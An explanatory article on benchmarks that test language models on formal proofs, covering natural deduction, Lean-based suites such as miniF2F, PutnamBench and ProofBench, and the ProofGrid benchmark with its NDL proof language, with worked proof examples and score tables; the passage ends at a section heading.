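# Benchmarks that test language models on natural-deduction and proof-assistant tasks: design choices and what they measure

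## What a machine-checkable proof is and how a benchmark scores one

A benchmark for language models is a set of problems and a rule for scoring the model's output. In mathematics and logic, the usual rule compares the model's final answer (a number, a formula, a yes or no) with a stored one. A smaller group of benchmarks requires a proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Some of these benchmarks use large systems that mathematicians also use, such as Lean. Others use a few logical rules that fit in the prompt.

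Benchmarks check the steps of a proof because bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A grader who sees only "1/4" can't detect the faulty method. Language models can also get the right answer without valid reasoning, for example by recalling a similar problem or guessing among a few options.

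*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites two attempts to measure the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave multi-step questions to five families of models and found the answers right about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) read model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 reached the correct final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's never was. These figures are out of date, because much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a smaller gap in the best and largest models they tested.

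If a sound checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows and each step is valid. But the check does not show how the model found the proof, so a model that memorized the proof gets the same score as one that worked it out.

### A proof in six lines

A proof starts from premises, which are assumed to be true, and must reach a conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when it is true in every case in which all the premises are true. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" mean, but "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use this pair to distinguish formal entailment, which depends only on the form of the sentences, from the looser kind common in tests of language understanding. Proof checkers for pure logic work with formal entailment.

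Listing cases can show that the premises "A implies B" and "B implies C" entail the conclusion "A implies C". The letters stand for any statements, and A → B is short for "A implies B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. The three letters have eight combinations of true and false. Both premises hold in four of them: all three true, all three false, only C true, and only A false. A → C also holds in those four, so the premises entail it. But the number of cases doubles with each new letter, and the list doesn't show how to reason from the premises to the conclusion.

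A proof uses inference rules, each of which permits a new statement once the proof contains statements of a certain form. The best known is modus ponens, which permits B once the proof contains A → B and A.

Natural deduction, a style of proof that Gerhard Gentzen designed in the 1930s, also lets the writer make a temporary assumption. To prove "A implies C", the writer assumes A, uses it to derive C, then cancels the assumption and keeps only the implication. An assumption's scope is the part of the proof from where the writer makes it to where the writer cancels it. The Lean community's textbook chapter *Natural Deduction for Propositional Logic* compares this with a paragraph that begins "Let x be any number less than 100". The next paragraph cannot keep using that x. The full example follows.

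```
1.  A → B        premise
2.  B → C        premise
3.  |  A         assumption opened
4.  |  B         modus ponens, lines 1 and 3
5.  |  C         modus ponens, lines 2 and 4
6.  A → C        implication introduction, lines 3–5; assumption closed
```

A program can check this by keeping a list of the formulas available at each line. The list begins with the two premises, and line 3 adds A. At line 4 the program applies modus ponens to A → B and A, which are both on the list, and adds B. Line 5 adds C in the same way. At line 6 the program adds A → C and removes A, B and C, which all depended on the assumption, so any later line that cited B would fail.

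Now suppose the model leaves out line 4 and writes "C, modus ponens, lines 2 and 3". Both lines are available, but modus ponens on B → C needs B, and line 3 is A. The checker stops and reports a misapplied rule, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou class as a structural error. If the model had cited B without deriving it, the formulas would have fitted the rule, but B would have been missing from the list, which is a logic error. An unbalanced bracket is a syntax error.

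C, the formula on the faulty line, does follow from the three lines above it, but the checker rejects the line because the rule the model named does not yield C. Benchmark designers disagree about how heavily to penalize such an error.

### Proof assistants and small rule checkers

Lean is a proof assistant, software that mechanically checks the proofs people write in it. The example appears in the Lean community's *Propositional Logic in Lean*, and a self-contained version takes two lines.

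```
example (A B C : Prop) (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) : A → C :=
  fun h : A => h2 (h1 h)
```

The top line states the theorem in the checker's language, and the proof is underneath. The statement introduces three propositions, names the premises h1 and h2, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. *Propositions and Proofs*, part of Lean's official tutorial, treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So `fun h : A` assumes A and names that assumption h, `h1 h` is a proof of B, and `h2 (h1 h)` is a proof of C. The scope of h ends with the expression.

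The earlier slip, skipping B, becomes `h2 h` in Lean. The error message then has this form, in the wording that the Lean community (2025) has in its chat archive:

```
Application type mismatch: In the application
  h2 h
the argument
  h
has type
  A
but is expected to have type
  B
```

Lean users more often write proofs with tactics, commands that carry out one or many proof steps.

```
example (A B C : Prop) (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) : A → C := by
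  intro h
  have h3 : B := h1 h
  exact h2 h3
```

Here `intro` opens the assumption, `have` records B as an intermediate result, and `exact` supplies the proof of C. Each of these tactics does very little, but others do much more. The tactic `tauto` proves this whole example by itself, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for non-linear arithmetic, may stand for many thousands of primitive steps. A model that writes `tauto` here has shown that it knows which tactic fits, but not whether it could have found lines 3 to 6.

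The guarantee that a proof is correct comes from the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects it, rather than from the automation that helps build it. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic produces an explicit proof term, and the kernel only checks these terms. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof attempt fail, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel could itself have bugs. The manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* lists independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself alongside the C++ original, and Lean's developers want more of them for cross-checking. Rocq, another proof assistant, also separates a small trusted core from the rest of the system.

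A proof assistant also comes with a library of proved results that a new proof can cite by name. Lean's library is Mathlib. Even a beginner's chapter such as *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* opens with commands that load part of it.

A small rule checker has none of this apparatus. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, used one for a logic whose only connective is "implies". Their proofs are numbered lists in which every line needs one of three justifications: it is a premise, it is an instance of one of two axioms, or it comes by modus ponens from earlier lines. The axioms are X → (Y → X) and (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z)), with any formulas in place of X, Y and Z. There are no temporary assumptions, and the running example comes out like this:

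```
1.  (B → C) → (A → (B → C))                      first axiom
2.  B → C                                        premise
3.  A → (B → C)                                  modus ponens, lines 1 and 2
4.  (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))          second axiom
5.  (A → B) → (A → C)                            modus ponens, lines 4 and 3
6.  A → B                                        premise
7.  A → C                                        modus ponens, lines 5 and 6
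```

The checker accepts a proof if every justification is correct and the goal appears on some line. It doesn't search for missing steps, so the model has to write out all the logic. Xia and colleagues concede that such proofs are hard for people to follow, but they chose the system because they expected a model to learn its few rules more easily. Natural deduction needs more rules but gives more readable proofs.

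A small checker that a research group writes for one benchmark is harder to trust than Lean's kernel, which many people have used and examined. The small checker may have had no readers outside the group. Arkoudas and Batzoglou complain that several logic benchmarks rely entirely on such home-made Python code.

### What the designer has to decide

Two benchmarks can both claim to test proof and still differ on nearly everything that moves the score. Six decisions matter most.

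One design choice is the language of the problem, which may be ordinary English, stilted English that a program generates from logical formulas, or symbols throughout. The form of the output is closely tied to this choice and may be a yes or no, a number, a chain of reasoning in English, or a complete formal proof. A yes-or-no test measures verdict accuracy, the share of judgments that are right, whatever reasons the model gives. Free-form English proofs are hard to grade because ordinary language is ambiguous and nobody has an algorithm that reliably separates good proofs from bad ones.

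Problems also differ in how much subject knowledge they require. The A-B-C example requires none, but a model may be unable to prove a theorem in number theory if it does not know the right lemma. Knowledge can also shorten the work. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no two neighbours match. Anyone who knows that a cycle of odd length makes this impossible can answer as soon as they spot one.

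The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model that succeeds one time in four on every problem, independently each time, has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. In practice testers can record n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random draw of k attempts includes a success:

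1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The average over all problems estimates pass@k. A high pass@k is useful in practice for proofs because the checker identifies the attempt that worked, whereas with bare answers somebody would still have to determine which of the eight was right.

The designer must also decide whether the model can use the checker while it works. If it can, error messages go back to the model, which may then revise its proof before scoring. The message about `h2 h` above nearly reveals the correction because it contains the formula that the step needs. Without feedback, a model that makes the same mistake fails the whole problem.

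A model's score can also depend heavily on how the grader treats small errors. Strict accuracy is the share of problems whose proof passes the checker exactly as the model wrote it. Corrected accuracy is the share that passes after the grader repairs or overlooks small errors, such as a missing semicolon, or "B and A" where the rule gives "A and B". On 400 problems in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a strict accuracy of 60% and a corrected accuracy of 94% for the same set of proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

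There are three main views on how to combine these choices. One is that models should work in a full proof assistant, as they do on miniF2F, a set of 488 formally stated mathematics problems, because that is where people do serious formal mathematics. Another is that models should use a natural-deduction language small enough to explain in the prompt, such as NDL in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark ProofGrid, so that the score depends less on what a model has already seen. The third is that problems and proofs should be in English, the language in which most people argue and read arguments, even though grading is then less certain.

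## The case for testing models in a full proof assistant

The first reason to test models in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq is that an established kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust a research group's own code. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, contrast this with benchmarks that ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, and need a specially written program to test each answer. The maintainers of one such benchmark withdrew two problems in July 2026 because the programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

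The problems are also real mathematics, set as exam questions or posed by people who wanted to know the answer. Because the kernel can check a proof without an answer key, a benchmark can include an open conjecture as easily as a homework exercise, provided somebody can state it in Lean. The difficulty of the test is therefore limited only by what mathematicians can think to ask. If a model proves an open conjecture, the result is a new theorem that is useful beyond the benchmark.

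### From a problem in English to a verdict

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) set the pattern that later benchmarks followed. It contains 488 problems with handwritten formal statements, split evenly into a test set and a validation set, which developers can use to tune a system before the final test. Of the 244 test problems, 130 come from MATH, a collection of English-language competition exercises. Most of the others come from contests, including 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A trained person needed about 15 minutes to formalise a problem, and a reviewer needed about half that to check it.

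A problem that asks for an answer, such as "Find all functions such that...", is harder to formalize because it is not a theorem. Zheng and colleagues wrote the correct answer into the statement and left the model to prove it, which they concede is sometimes much easier than the original problem. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, faced the same difficulty with about 60% of the problems from the Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. They moved the answer into a separate definition, which a tester can fill in or leave blank so that the model has to find the answer as well as prove it. Their first release had 640 problems in Lean and Isabelle, 412 of them also in Coq (now called Rocq).

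One Putnam problem from 1988 is short enough to show whole. It says that for any integers m and n that are at least 2, there are positive integers p, q and r with mn = pq + qr + rp + 1. With the letters changed and the proof compressed, it looks like this in Lean:

```
example (m n : ℤ) (hm : 2 ≤ m) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q r : ℤ, 0 < p ∧ 0 < q ∧ 0 < r ∧
      m * n = p * q + q * r + r * p + 1 :=
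  ⟨m - 1, n - 1, 1, by linarith, by linarith, by linarith, by ring⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there are" and ∧ means "and". The last line is the whole proof. It gives m − 1, n − 1 and 1 as the three numbers, then calls the tactic `linarith` to show that each is positive and `ring` to confirm the algebra. The only idea needed is the choice of numbers, since Lean automates the other steps.

In a test, the model receives a theorem statement followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and must replace the placeholder with a proof. The grader then compiles the file, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof. A careful grader also lists the axioms the proof uses, because a file that still contains `sorry` or declares the theorem as a new axiom would otherwise pass.

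ProofBench applies this procedure to graduate mathematics. Six people with long experience of Lean chose 200 problems from qualifying exams and textbooks and wrote the formal statements, which others then reviewed (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *FormalProofBench*). They included a problem only if Mathlib already had the definitions and results needed to prove it. The model gets the problem in English and in Lean, and has 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code, read the error messages and submit one final proof. It scores one if Lean accepts the proof and zero otherwise. The company Vals AI runs the public leaderboard on 100 of the problems, which it keeps private to keep them out of training data.

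A sample item on Vals AI's *ProofBench* page shows how much detail a Lean proof can require. The model must prove that there is a bounded, continuous function f on the positive numbers that tends to zero at infinity, yet the integral of |f| to the power p is infinite for every p above zero. The function 1/log(x + 2) works because every power of a logarithm grows more slowly than x. A textbook could prove this in a few lines. The accepted Lean proof uses the same function and takes 66 lines, most of which establish inequalities and integrability conditions that a human reader would fill in without noticing.

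### Scores from 2021 to October 2026

The first scores on miniF2F depended a good deal on Lean itself. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-f, a 700-million-parameter language model trained on Mathlib, and it proved 24.6% of the test problems in one attempt and 29.2% in eight. A simple search program that tried tactics from a fixed list, without a language model, proved 18%. In Metamath, a proof assistant without high-level tactics, GPT-f proved 1.3% in one attempt. The researchers took this as a reason to pair models with powerful tactics, but it is also a reason not to treat the 24.6% as a measure of the model alone.

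PutnamBench was much harder. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each of the 640 Lean problems, and it solved only one, the 1988 problem above.

Two developers have since reported scores at or near the top. The French company Mistral AI covers both older benchmarks in its *Leanstral 1.5* announcement; Leanstral is its free model built for Lean. Logical Intelligence built a proving system to verify software and then tried it on competition problems, according to its *Aleph prover* page.

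| Benchmark | Date | System and setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 244 test problems | 2021 | GPT-f in Lean, one attempt | 24.6% | Zheng and colleagues |
| miniF2F, both sets | July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | Mistral AI |
| PutnamBench, 640 problems | 2024 | GPT-4, ten attempts | 1 solved | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5, eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens | 587 solved | Mistral AI |
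| PutnamBench, 672 problems | August 2026 | Aleph Prover, repeated runs with rising budgets | 672 solved | Logical Intelligence |
| ProofBench, 200 problems | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 40 turns | 33.5% | Ravi and colleagues |
| ProofBench v1.1, 100 problems | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, 40 turns, one run each | 100% | Vals AI |
| ProofBench v1.1, 100 problems | October 2026 | AlephProver, own tools, up to $500 and 24 hours per problem | 100% | Vals AI |

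The best systems can no longer improve on any of the three benchmarks, and they now differ only in cost. Leanstral cost about $4 per Putnam problem. Aleph Prover cost about $74 per problem on average and $1,469 for the most expensive one. For one proof, it called the Lean checker 37,061 times. It also needed corrected statements for 28 of the problems.

The token budget can affect a PutnamBench score more than the choice of model does, so a score reported without its budget is hard to interpret. Mistral AI found that Leanstral, given eight attempts per problem, solved 44 problems when each attempt could use up to 50,000 tokens, 244 at 200,000, 493 at one million and 587 at four million.

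English solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, so part of the rise could come from recall. New exams are a better test because a model cannot have memorised solutions to those particular problems. On December 6, 2025, as each session of the Putnam began, an official proctor gave the problems to the company Axiom. Its system solved all twelve in Lean, eight before the exam ended, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

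Scores on the ProofBench leaderboard are hard to compare. Vals AI warns that scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with earlier ones, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% is not an exact measure of progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, notes that each model appears at a single reasoning-effort setting, which Vals AI chooses. Specialised provers run under different conditions. AlephProver first scored 99% with a limit of $75 and 90 minutes per problem. It reached 100% only after its developer asked for a larger budget, and the last proof, in algebraic geometry, cost $113. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, scored 86%, but Vals AI could not switch off its web search, which Aristotle used on 60 of the 100 problems.

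Lower on the leaderboard, the scores partly measure whether a model submits its proofs in time, as well as its mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it rarely submitted a proof before its 40 turns ran out, although Lean accepted nearly every proof it did submit. Vals AI had tried to prevent this with a turn counter, warnings starting when ten turns remained, and a final turn on which the model could only submit.

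### Harder material

Once a benchmark is saturated, designers can look for harder theorems or test more of the work that surrounds a proof. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does both. It draws on 143 papers that four leading theoretical computer science conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. For each paper, five specialists, assisted by GPT-5.6 Sol, prepared a summary of one main result in fewer than 36 words, the full theorem in both English and Lean, a proof sketch in English, and a complete Lean proof. The Lean proofs average almost 1,900 lines.

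The benchmark has four tasks. In each, the model starts from material that the specialists checked, so a mistake in one task does not lower the score on the next.

| The model receives | The model writes | How it is graded | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | Theorem in English | Another language model scores it out of 100 | 67.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Theorem in English | Theorem in Lean | A program tries to prove it equivalent to the reference; eight attempts | 11.2 (Claude Opus 5) |
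| Theorem in English and Lean | Proof sketch in English | Another language model scores it out of 100 | 68.7 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Theorem in Lean | Proof in Lean | Lean; eight attempts | 28.7 (Claude Opus 5) |

Wang and colleagues added the proof sketches because models in early trials often failed to write a rigorous proof straight from the formal statement. A sketch shows whether the model at least found a sensible strategy. The scores of 68.7 for sketches and 28.7 for proofs suggest that models can often outline a proof that they cannot complete in Lean, but the two scores are in different units. The sketch score is an average of points that a language model awards for logic, completeness, correctness and clarity, and a flawed sketch still earns some. The proof score is the percentage of theorems with a finished proof.

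Wang and colleagues conclude from the 11.2 figure that the main bottleneck is turning a claim into a formal statement, more than proving it. They are probably right that this is hard, because a research paper uses its own definitions and each has to be written in Lean. But the grading program counts a statement as correct only if it can prove that the statement and the reference imply each other. A correct statement that uses different definitions can be marked wrong because the program didn't find the proof, so the true figure may well be higher.

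Claude Opus 5 scored 99% on ProofBench but 28.7% on the proving task here. The tools and the number of attempts also differ, but the drop is much too large for those differences alone to explain, so a new set of theorems was enough to make Lean a demanding test again.

The Lean project's website hosts a leaderboard, lean-eval, which is another attempt to keep tests difficult as models improve. It uses hard theorems that usually have a published proof in English, and anyone can submit problems or solutions. Lean checks only that a proof is correct, not that it is readable or reusable.

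### Open problems

The case for testing models in Lean is much stronger if skill in Lean extends beyond exercises. George Tsoukalas, who led the work on PutnamBench, later tested this with a team at Google DeepMind. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that an agent proved or disproved nine of 353 formal statements of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

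The agent starts with a Lean file that contains the theorem and a `sorry`. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, typically by breaking the theorem into smaller lemmas, each with its own `sorry`. Lean checks the file after every edit. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad problems, tries to prove or disprove the individual lemmas. Cheaper models rank the partial proofs, and later attempts build on the promising ones. The run ends when no `sorry` is left or after 3,000 rounds.

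Erdős problem 125 is an example of the kind of result this produces. It concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. The agent proved that they do not, because the share is as close to zero as one likes for some arbitrarily large N. Its first proof plan depended on one large lemma that AlphaProof could not prove. Gemini split the lemma into three parts, starting from the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, and AlphaProof then proved all three.

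"Nine Erdős problems" overstates the result a little. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, and Adamczewski point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. Two of the seven remain open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also retried the nine solved statements with a much simpler agent that just alternates between Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hard ones. The test could not show whether the simple agent would have found those nine in a search of all 353 statements, or might have solved others.

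Adamczewski (2026) provides better evidence in *OEIS Open*. He ran general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures, with a command line, a text editor and a counter for the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them under a limit of $50 each, more than three times as many as the DeepMind agent, at a similar cost per solution. It was also a slightly newer model, so the improvement wasn't all due to the simple tools. Still, his set-up is close to ProofBench's, and it was enough to settle open questions.

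The difficulty of those questions is less clear. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, posed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. Many may have been open because hardly anybody had tried to resolve them.

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős to remove that doubt. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which has a perfect score on ProofBench, resolved none. Further runs of GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets brought its total to five and cost more than $220,000 in computing. By late October,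 Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved, including solutions by other groups, with or without AI.

Three models appear both on ProofBench and on a random sample of 100 of the OEIS conjectures, where Adamczewski allowed $200 per conjecture.

| Model | ProofBench | OEIS sample | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 29% | not tested |

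The three models rank in the same order on ProofBench and on the open conjectures, which fits the claim that the skill carries over to research. But the gap between the first and last model shrinks from 64 points on ProofBench to 15 on the open conjectures, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. A model with a high ProofBench score can probably settle some neglected conjectures, but the score is a poor guide to whether it can settle famous ones.

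### What a solved problem is worth

Formal statements are also useful outside benchmarks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, maintained by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. A statement written before anyone claims a proof is a neutral standard for judging the claim. In 2026 people used the collection to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra, and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI used the collection's statement, with minor adaptations, for its machine-checked proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

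The DeepMind agent has done similar work on a smaller scale. It settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. In optimisation, the researchers let it vary the step sizes of an algorithm while it searched for a proof, and it found a schedule with a better guarantee than the known one. Lean verified both proofs, so the mathematicians could rely on them without first checking every line. *Formal Conjectures* also explains that the maintainers regularly run provers on the collection because an unexpectedly easy proof often exposes a mistake in the statement.

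The same features limit what such a test can cover. Zheng and colleagues concentrated on algebra, number theory and inequalities partly because geometry and combinatorics were hard to state in most proof assistants. PutnamBench has few geometry and probability problems for a similar reason. Mathlib has grown since then, but Adamczewski and Bloom could still include only conjectures that they could state using its definitions or short additions to them. Their grader also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often accept such a result as settling the matter.

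Even when a statement can be expressed using Mathlib, its proof may rely on standard results that Mathlib lacks. The model then has to prove those first, which may take more work than the new argument. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. A model scores zero whether it had no proof or had a good one that it couldn't write in Lean.

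## The case for a small natural-deduction language

A model's score on Lean tasks depends on how much Lean and mathematics it has learned, as well as on how well it reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built ProofGrid to test reasoning with as little help from stored knowledge as possible. Its problems use letters with no particular meaning, so there are no lemmas to remember. Most of its proofs are in NDL, a language small enough to explain in full, with examples, in a few pages of the prompt.

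Arkoudas and Batzoglou use psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge that people build up through instruction. They argue that most benchmarks let models rely on crystallized knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of fluid reasoning. Their example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition, and slightly outscored o3. On ProofGrid, however, it consistently ranks in the bottom half of 24 models, and on one set of hard problems it scored 6% against o3's 22%.

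ProofGrid also separates models that score similarly on other benchmarks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems with short answers. On ProofGrid's basic proof-writing task they score 35%, 49% and 94%. The task clearly measures something that MATH 500 misses, but it may not be reasoning, because a model could also score lower by handling an unfamiliar notation badly.

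Arkoudas and Batzoglou left out puzzles with a known solution method, such as Sudoku, and yes-or-no questions that a model could pass to a standard solver. They argue that writing proofs is different because a model would have to build a whole proof system while answering. This argument holds only if the model has no tools. They used automated theorem provers to write some of the benchmark's proofs, so a model that could run such a prover and translate its output would need to do much less reasoning.

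### How NDL works

In NDL, "and" is written as `&`, "or" as `|`, "not" as `~`, "implies" as `==>` and "if and only if" as `<==>`. A basic step names one of 24 rules and the formulas to apply it to, as in `mp on premise-1, A`, where `mp` is modus ponens. The writer can put the expected conclusion before the step, followed by `BY`. The checker then computes what the rule yields and rejects the step if the two formulas differ.

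A temporary assumption goes after the word `assume`, and the steps that depend on it go inside braces. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term "assumption base" for the formulas available at a given point.

One of their sample proofs derives "B or D" from three premises. Without its comments, it looks like this:

```
 1  assert premise-1 := (A ==> B)
 2  assert premise-2 := (~A ==> C)
 3  assert premise-3 := (C ==> D)
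 4  (A | ~A) BY ex-middle on A;
 5  assume A {
 6    B BY mp on premise-1, A;
 7    (B | D) BY left-either on B, D
 8  };
 9  assume (~A) {
10    C BY mp on premise-2, (~A);
11    D BY mp on premise-3, C;
12    (B | D) BY right-either on B, D
13  };
14  (B | D) BY cases on (A | ~A), (A ==> B | D), (~A ==> B | D)
```

Lines 1 to 3 put the premises in the assumption base. Line 4 adds "A or not A", which the rule of excluded middle gives for any formula. The plan is to derive B | D in both cases.

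Line 5 opens the case in which A is true and adds A to the base. On line 6, modus ponens derives B from premise-1 and A, which matches the formula before `BY`. On line 7, `left-either` joins B and D with "or". Only the left formula, B, has to be available, so the writer can include D without having proved it. When line 8 closes the block, the checker removes A, B and B | D from the base and adds A ==> (B | D).

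Line 9 opens the case in which A is false. Line 10 derives C from premise-2, and line 11 derives D from premise-3. B has been unavailable since line 8, so line 12 uses `right-either`, which needs only the right-hand formula, D. Line 13 closes the block and leaves ~A ==> (B | D). On line 14, `cases` takes an "or" statement and one implication for each side of it. All three are in the base, so the checker adds B | D, which is the goal.

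Arkoudas and Batzoglou built the checker on Athena, an existing proof system whose language includes all of NDL, so ProofGrid doesn't depend entirely on new code. They added a layer that tolerates small errors, and they emphasize corrected accuracy when reporting scores.

### Four types of task

ProofGrid has 15 tasks. The table shows the number of problems in brackets where a task's size matters for reading its results. Tasks with names ending in "-c" are challenge tasks, which only the strongest models attempted.

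| Type | What the model has to do | Propositional logic | Equational logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Prove a goal from premises | PL1-PW (400), PL2-PW (200), PL3-PW (300), PL4-PW, PL4-PW-c | EQ-ER |
| Checking | Judge a proof and find its first error | PL1-PC (300), PL1-PC-c (50), PL3-PC | EQ-PC |
| Masking | Restore hidden formulas and rule names | PL1-PM (300), PL1-PM-c (50) | |
| Gap-filling | Supply missing stretches of proof | PL1-GF (200), PL1-GF-c (50) | EQ-GF |

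In equational logic every statement is an equation, and a proof replaces equals with equals. For example, f(a) = b and g(b) = c imply g(f(a)) = c, whatever f and g mean. Tasks in equational logic need no proof language beyond the equations. In the gap-filling version, models also had to report their confidence, and many were much too confident.

The shorter conference version, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025), already had all four types, though it called masking "proof inpainting". It came with more than 10,000 deduction problems and their proofs.

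The PL1 problems are easy. Three quarters of those in the writing task have three letters or fewer, so someone who can parse the brackets can usually prove them by going through a few cases. The shortest correct proof any model found for each problem averaged 20 lines.

### Restoring and completing proofs

For the masking task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou hid between 30% and 90% of the formulas and rule names that they could hide in each of 300 correct proofs. The second half of the sample proof above becomes:

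```
assume MASK8 {
  MASK9 BY mp on premise-2, MASK10;
  D BY mp on MASK11, MASK12;
  MASK13 BY right-either on B, D
};
MASK14 BY cases on (A | ~A), MASK15, MASK16
```

The last line is the best place to start. It splits on A | ~A, so MASK15 and MASK16 must be implications that start from A and from ~A. An earlier block covers A, so MASK8 is ~A. Premise-2 is ~A ==> C, so MASK10 is ~A and MASK9 is C. The next line must derive D from premise-3 and C. MASK13 and MASK14 are both B | D.

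The grader inserts the model's answers and checks the resulting proof rather than comparing the answers with the original, since several answers may work. A model may also reply that no solution exists, which is always wrong. GPT-4o gave that reply for 222 of the 300 proofs.

One wrong value fails the whole proof, so even a low error rate per mask causes more failures as proofs get longer. A model that gets each mask right 99% of the time, independently, will restore a proof with 60 masks only about 55% of the time. At 99.9% per mask, it would succeed 94% of the time. Most weaker models scored close to zero once proofs reached 30 to 35 lines, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no decline.

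Gap-filling removes whole steps or blocks. In this example, the premises are C | (A & E), C ==> D and A <==> (E ==> D), and the goal is E ==> D.

```
left-iff on premise-3;
GAP-1;
assume E {
  case1 := assume C {
    mp on premise-2, C
  };
  case2 := assume (A & E) {
    left-and on (A & E);
    mp on (A ==> (E ==> D)), A;
    GAP-2
  };
  GAP-3
}
```

The outer block has to end in D so that closing it gives E ==> D. The first case gets D from C, so the second must get D from A & E. Just before GAP-2, the proof has derived E ==> D, and the outer assumption supplies E. One use of modus ponens therefore fills the gap. GAP-3 combines the two cases:

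```
cases on premise-1, (C ==> D), ((A & E) ==> D)
```

GAP-1 contributes nothing. The model that wrote the original proof had put a redundant step there, and any valid step will do.

The table compares corrected accuracy on the three PL1 tasks in which a model has to produce proof text.

| Model | Writing | Masking | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
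| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 81% | 75% |
| Grok-4 | 85% | 82% | 69% |
| o3 | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 5% | 1% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that completing a proof is harder than writing one from scratch because a model writing its own proof can choose its plan, whereas one filling gaps must work out and follow somebody else's. That would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 scored lower on gap-filling. But the two tasks use different problems, and some of the difference in scores has nothing to do with planning. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 57% on writing proofs and 14% on gap-filling. In 135 of its 200 gap-filling answers, it returned a stray piece of NDL instead of a list of gaps and their contents.

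### Finding the first error

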